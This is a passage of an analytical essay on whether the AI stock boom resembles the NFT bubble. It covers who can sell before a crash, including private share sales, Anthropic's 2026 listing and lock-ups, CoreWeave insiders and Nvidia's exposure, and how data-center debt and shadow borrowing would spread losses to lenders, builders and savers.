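Kress is expected to continue the reduction in financing that Huang had begun, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *'I don't even need you guys'* (Dina, 2026). A reduction would test Baker's prediction directly. Nvidia forecast $130 billion of sales for the quarter to January, about 4% more per week than in the previous quarter, when total sales grew 20%. But customers placed many of those orders while Huang was still in charge, and limited supply can slow sales as easily as weak demand. Sales to neoclouds later in 2027 will be better evidence, since those customers are least able to buy without Nvidia's help.

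## Who could sell before an AI crash, and who could not

Nobody can yet say whether AI shares are overpriced. If they are, the people who still own them, or have lent against them, when the price falls will lose money. It is already fairly clear which investors can sell and how quickly, and most are in a different position from NFT owners in 2021.

| | NFTs in 2021 and 2022 | AI companies in 2026 |
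|---|---|---|
| Income from use | None paid to owners | Large sales, but heavy spending |
| Price of early entry | Low fixed price, open to most people | Private funding rounds, closed to most people |
| Ease of exit | Any time, if a buyer appeared | Limited before a listing and for months after it |
| Short selling | Practically impossible | Easy for large listed companies, very hard for unlisted ones |
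| Public records | Every sale, without names | Insiders' trades by name, but few private sales |
| Who holds the loss | The last buyers | Shareholders, suppliers and lenders |

The biggest difference between AI companies and NFTs is income. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to SmartAsset, and its customers would keep paying even if nobody wanted its shares. If a share trades at $100 and its future profits are worth $60, a crash may take it to $60 or somewhat lower, while an NFT picture that few people want for its own sake can lose nearly all its value.

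Income doesn't rule out a bubble, though. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* compares AI with the canal boom of the 1830s, the British railway boom of the 1840s, the electricity boom of the 1920s and the dot-com boom. Each began with a real technical advance, drew in more money than the business could repay, and ended in a recession.

Anyone with a crypto wallet could try to mint an NFT at the issuer's price. Private funding rounds are open mainly to funds, large companies and rich individuals. Anthropic's valuation rose about fivefold between September 2025 and May 2026, and most savers could benefit only by owning stock in companies with a stake in Anthropic, such as Amazon.

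A sceptic can sell Nvidia shares short on any trading day, which should keep the price closer to investors' average opinion than NFT prices were. But OpenAI's shares don't trade on an exchange, and soon after a company lists, short sellers may find few shares to borrow.

Unlike wallet owners, directors and executives of listed American companies must report trades in their company's shares by name within two business days. Most private share sales before a listing are not disclosed publicly.

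### Selling before a listing

Staff and early investors in a private company usually need its permission to sell. Many companies arrange the sale themselves, choosing the buyers and limiting how much each person can sell. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation, Reuters reported. SoftBank was among the buyers. Some Anthropic staff also sold shares privately, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*.

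These sales are weak evidence of what the sellers expected. Someone whose savings are nearly all in one company's shares has good reason to sell some of them at any price. Selling early can also mean missing a higher price. A person who sold Anthropic shares at the February 2026 valuation of $380 billion would have received more than twice as much by waiting until May.

### Anthropic's listing

A stock market listing creates a much larger market for a company's shares, but existing owners often can't sell there at first. When the rocket company SpaceX and the chipmaker Cerebras listed in 2026, existing shareholders sold nothing in the offerings, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported in August that Anthropic might let existing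 shareholders sell some stock in its offering and might also make them wait longer than usual to sell the rest.

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 18 November 2026. A week earlier it had proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). The final price was $83. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed two days later at $88.30. At that close, investors who got shares at $83 were up 6%, and those who bought at the opening price were down 21%.

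The first group was in much the same position as NFT minters, and could have made 34% by selling at the opening price. If Anthropic sold the 825 million shares it had proposed, the gap between the two prices was worth about $23.5 billion in total. Buyers at the opening price were more like people who bought an NFT from a minter on the day of the mint, except that they owned part of a business with large sales. On 23 November, Morningstar's analysts valued the shares at $92. By that estimate, $88.30 was a reasonable price and $111.50 was too high.

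OpenAI's shareholders will probably have to wait until 2027 for a listing, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*.

### What happens when a lock-up ends

Insiders usually agree not to sell their shares for a set period after a listing, typically 180 days. This lock-up reassures new buyers that staff and early investors won't sell all at once. A 180-day lock-up from Anthropic's listing would end in mid-May 2027. The company's filing lists several dates on which additional restricted shares may become eligible for resale, and MarketWatch estimates that insiders own billions of shares they can't yet sell.

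A lock-up can raise the price while it lasts. Suppose a company lists 100 of its 1,000 shares. 2,000 investors might each buy one share, their valuations are spread evenly from $50 to $150, and nobody can sell short. The 100 most optimistic investors buy the shares, and the price settles at about $145. If insiders sell another 400 shares when the lock-up ends, it takes 500 investors to hold all the listed shares, and the price drops to $125 without any bad news. Buyers who foresaw this would have waited, so the early price can be this high only if many of them overlook or underestimate the coming sales.

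*DotCom Mania* (2003), by the economists Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson, links the collapse of internet shares to the unprecedented number of expiring lock-ups and the insider selling that followed. They found that short selling these shares was difficult and expensive, so optimists set the prices. Many internet companies had listed in 1999, and when their lock-ups ended over the following year, owners who had doubts could sell. They also found that internet shares did as much as 33% worse than comparable investments, on average, in the long run after their lock-ups ended.

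The timing fits, but other things also changed in 2000. The economist Paul Schultz (2008) compared internet companies whose lock-ups were ending with other internet companies. Share prices fell in both groups, so the extra supply of shares can't be the whole explanation. The end of a lock-up also usually has a small effect. Laura Field and Gordon Hanka (2001) studied nearly 2,000 lock-ups from 1988 to 1997 and found that prices fell by an average of about 1.5% over the three days around the end date.

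The lock-up is mainly a risk for an insider who expects a crash. An insider at a company that listed in early March 2000 could not sell until about the end of August, but Nasdaq computer and software shares had lost more than a third of their value by the end of April.

### What CoreWeave's insiders did

CoreWeave, the AI cloud company whose unsold capacity Nvidia has promised to buy, listed in March 2025 at $40 a share. Its three founders had already sold about $488 million of shares privately, according to TechCrunch's reading of the listing documents. The share price passed $180 in June, when other insiders could not yet sell.

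The lock-up ended in mid-August, two days after the company published its quarterly results. Over those two days, the shares fell by about a third, to around $100. The quarterly loss was larger than investors had expected, so it's impossible to say how much of the fall came from expected share sales after the lock-up. Executives and directors then began to sell regularly, many under plans that set the dates or prices in advance.

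Anyone who invested before the listing and sold at $100 still did very well, despite missing the top by a wide margin. Like most successful NFT traders, they got rich because they had bought early at a low price. The founders kept most of their shares, which suggests they didn't expect a collapse, although large shareholders can't sell everything without causing one. *Investors Are Getting Palpably Nervous About the AI Industry's Financial Situation* (Tangermann, 2026) reported in November 2026 that CoreWeave's shares had since fallen for months.

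### Suppliers that can't leave

Nvidia has far fewer ways to exit before a crash. About 40% of the $109.7 billion of stakes it held in October 2026 was in listed companies, whose shares it could sell on an exchange. But many of these companies are customers that need a high share price to raise money for more chips, so selling many of these shares would hurt Nvidia's chip sales. The rest of its stakes are mainly in unlisted companies, which are harder to sell. Nvidia can't sell its guarantees, and its obligation in Ohio doesn't begin until about 2028.

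A trader who rides a bubble can sell by the end of the day, but a crash would leave Nvidia with the combined losses that Kisner warned about. This suggests that Nvidia believes in its customers or thinks the extra sales are worth the risk, and that it is not preparing for a crash.

A company's managers and shareholders can sell their shares even when the company can't get out of its commitments. Jensen Huang sold 6 million Nvidia shares for about $1 billion between June and October 2025, under a plan he had adopted that March. This was less than 1% of his holding, so it is weak evidence that he expected the price to fall. But executives can agree to guarantees that last for decades and sell their shares long before anyone knows whether the company will have to pay.

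Some of Nvidia's largest customers can end their data center leases early. The BIS notes that cloud companies increasingly have other firms build data centers, which they then lease on long contracts with exit clauses. If a cloud company leaves, the building's owner has to find another tenant.

### Looking for people who are riding AI shares

Fund managers seem to have been riding a bubble in October 2025. In Bank of America's survey that month, 54% said AI shares were in a bubble. Yet the managers held only 3.8% of their portfolios in cash, and those who owned more shares than usual outnumbered those who owned fewer by 32 percentage points.

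The two results may come from different people. The published figures would fit 32% of managers owning more shares than usual and none owning fewer, in which case all of that 32% could have been among the 46% who didn't call AI shares a bubble. They would also fit 66% owning more and 34% owning fewer, in which case at least 20% of all managers must have seen a bubble and owned more shares than usual. The ownership figures also cover all kinds of shares, so a manager could have sold AI companies and bought banks.

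Managers may also hold AI shares because they fear trailing the market. The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026) puts the ten largest companies at 36% to 40% of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. A manager whose clients compare results with that index can't avoid those companies without a large risk of falling behind it. A manager with 20% of a portfolio in AI companies that make up 30% of the index is in effect betting against them.

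Some large investors took profits on Nvidia in 2025 but put money into other AI-related companies, much as hedge funds moved from one technology share to the next in 1999 and 2000. Peter Thiel's fund sold all its Nvidia shares between July and September and bought Microsoft and Apple. SoftBank sold its whole Nvidia stake for $5.8 billion in October and needed the money for its investment in OpenAI.

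Stanley Druckenmiller, whose firm rode the internet bubble, also sold early this time. He told CNBC in May 2024 that he had cut his Nvidia holding, and that AI might be overhyped in the short run but underhyped in the long run. By October he was calling the sale a big mistake. He seems to have sold because of the price, and he thought the technology would eventually justify more investment.

Michael Burry, known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, called AI a bubble. In late 2025 his fund reported holding options that would pay out if Nvidia's shares fell. He then decided to return his clients' money, telling them his view of what shares were worth had long been out of step with the market. Like Julian Robertson at Tiger, he chose to stay out of the boom and closed his fund while prices were high.

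In August 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI. OpenAI was then preparing the sale in which its staff sold $6.6 billion of shares. But Altman also called AI the most important thing to happen in a very long time, and OpenAI kept committing itself to enormous spending on computing, which he would have had good reason to limit if he expected a collapse.

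There is evidence that many investors thought AI shares were too expensive, and that many investors held them. But none of these cases involves an investor who called AI a bubble and then bought more, as Druckenmiller's firm did with technology stocks in 1999. Some fund managers are probably doing this. Finding them would require matching each manager's survey answers with that manager's trades.

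### What the fall since October adds

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. Alphabet lost well over half a trillion dollars of market value in late October, the largest fall in its history, according to Tangermann. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in one week in November, then recovered part of it. Semiconductor shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. The Nasdaq index closed at 24,187 on 4 December, according to Xinhua. That was about an eighth below its October record.

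This is a large fall, but smaller than the 40% that Greenwood and colleagues required to count a crash in an industry. It also doesn't prove that there was a bubble, because investors learned more about how much AI companies need to borrow. Anthropic's sales were still growing while share prices fell, which was not true of many internet companies in 2000.

There were also still buyers. Anthropic sold its shares above the proposed price range in the same week that the Nasdaq lost $4 trillion. By contrast, spending on NFTs fell by more than 80% between January and March 2022.

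The fall does show how some investors will end up selling. The Bank of England found that hedge funds made the market's moves larger by reducing their borrowing, Dow Jones reports. Suppose a fund has $100 of its own money, borrows another $100 and buys $200 of shares. If the shares fall by 25%, they are worth $150, and the fund has only $50 of its own. To return to borrowing one dollar for each dollar it owns, it must sell $50 of shares at the lower price, whatever it thinks they are worth. A fund that recognizes a bubble and plans to sell before the end can therefore still be forced to sell late.

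Anyone who sold in September now looks wise. Filings for the end of December, due in mid-February 2027, will show which large managers cut their holdings during the fall. Like the filings from 2000, they won't show why a manager sold.

### How debt spreads the losses

People who never bought an NFT lose little in an NFT crash, but AI companies have borrowed from a much wider group than NFT buyers. At first, the companies paid for most of their data centers with their own cash. In *Financing the AI boom*, published in January 2026, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees expected them to turn to debt but judged the risks to the wider economy moderate. By October, long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements were funding a growing share of the spending, according to Eren's *Building AI on credit* (2026).

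Usually, a separate company, or vehicle, owns a single data center. Investment firms provide most of its capital, and the cloud company that will use the building often takes a minority stake and signs a long lease (Insurance Journal, *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks*, 2026). The vehicle borrows most of the construction cost and repays it from the rent. The BIS note *Financing AI infrastructure boom on and off balance sheet borrowing* calls this "shadow borrowing" because the lease commits the cloud company to payments much like debt payments, but the debt doesn't appear in the cloud company's accounts.

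Meta set up a vehicle like this in October 2025 for a data center in Louisiana that would cost about $27 billion. Funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of it and Meta owns 20%. Meta's first lease lasts only four years, but Meta has guaranteed part of the building's value for the first 16 years.

A simpler example shows who would lose. Suppose a data center costs $20 billion, with $4 billion from its owners and $16 billion from lenders. After some years, rent has paid the debt down to $12 billion, and the cloud company uses its exit clause.

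| Billions of dollars | Building sells for 14 | Building sells for 9, no guarantee | Building sells for 9, debt guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders receive | 12 | 9 | 12 |
| Owners receive | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloud company pays | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The owners lose first, and lenders lose only if the building is worth less than the debt. As with the Ohio campus, that is most likely if demand for computing falls everywhere. A cloud company that gave a guarantee would then have to pay when its other income is probably falling too.

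### The lenders and savers behind the debt

The BIS note says private credit funds and other institutional investors hold this debt. Private credit funds lend directly to companies, using money from pension funds, insurers and, increasingly, individual savers. According to the BIS's annual report, these funds have quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology companies in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios. Several funds often lend to the same software company, so if it failed, they could all be hurt.

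These funds also have trouble exiting, because a fund that has lent money for five years can't get it back in three months. Yet individual investors in some funds have been asking for their money. The BIS reports that some funds sold assets to repay them, although the funds' contracts didn't require it. The investors who asked first got cash, leaving the rest with the assets the funds didn't sell.

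Banks are less directly exposed. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) finds that a fall in AI-related assets would not hurt euro area banks much by itself, but they could still lose money through their links with other lenders. Banks provide credit lines to the data center vehicles, for example, and a vehicle is most likely to draw on one when nobody else will lend to it.

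The engineering and construction firms that build data centers are further along the chain, and the BIS describes their finances as comparatively weak. If the cloud companies stopped building, these firms would lose their main source of work and might not be able to repay their debts, even if they had never bought AI shares.

According to Dow Jones, the Bank of England estimates that the biggest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank puts their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. These companies can probably pay much of that, since their profits are among the largest in the world. The weaker borrowers are the neoclouds, developers and financing vehicles that depend on the big cloud companies.

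### Shareholders who never chose AI

Many people own AI shares without having decided to. American companies make up about 64% of the MSCI Global index, which many funds around the world follow. Index funds buy a newly listed company once the index includes it, so workers whose pension money is in such a fund could end up buying the shares that Anthropic's insiders sell after the lock-up. Unlike NFT buyers, these workers can't decline the purchase without leaving the fund, but they are better protected because the fund also owns hundreds of other companies.

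American households have more of their wealth in shares than they did during the dot-com boom, so the BIS expects a large fall in share prices to reduce their spending more than it did then. The effects would reach other countries too. AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* reports a hypothetical Bank of England scenario from July in which a sharp fall in AI shares spreads to Britain and costs it as much as 2.2 percentage points of GDP. The scenario is not a forecast.

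Some public warnings go further than the evidence. The BIS said that a sudden reassessment of risk could be "similarly disruptive" to both the 2008 crisis and the brief panic of March 2020, but it called large simultaneous falls in shares and corporate bonds rare. The Next Web's headline in June, however, said that an AI bust could hit credit markets as hard as the 2008 crisis.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, is more measured. It calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says that trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to others. But it also found that the autumn's falls had done little damage outside the share market and that the British financial system had been resilient. Earlier that month, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said AI investment was helping the British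 economy, but warned that markets might overvalue the returns or that profits might arrive late, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026).

Late profits could cause a crisis even if the optimists are right about AI. A shareholder who believes in a company can wait ten years for it to succeed, but a financing vehicle that owns a data center and has debt due in five years must repay it or borrow again by then. If lenders are nervous that year, the vehicle's owners may lose the data center shortly before it becomes valuable.
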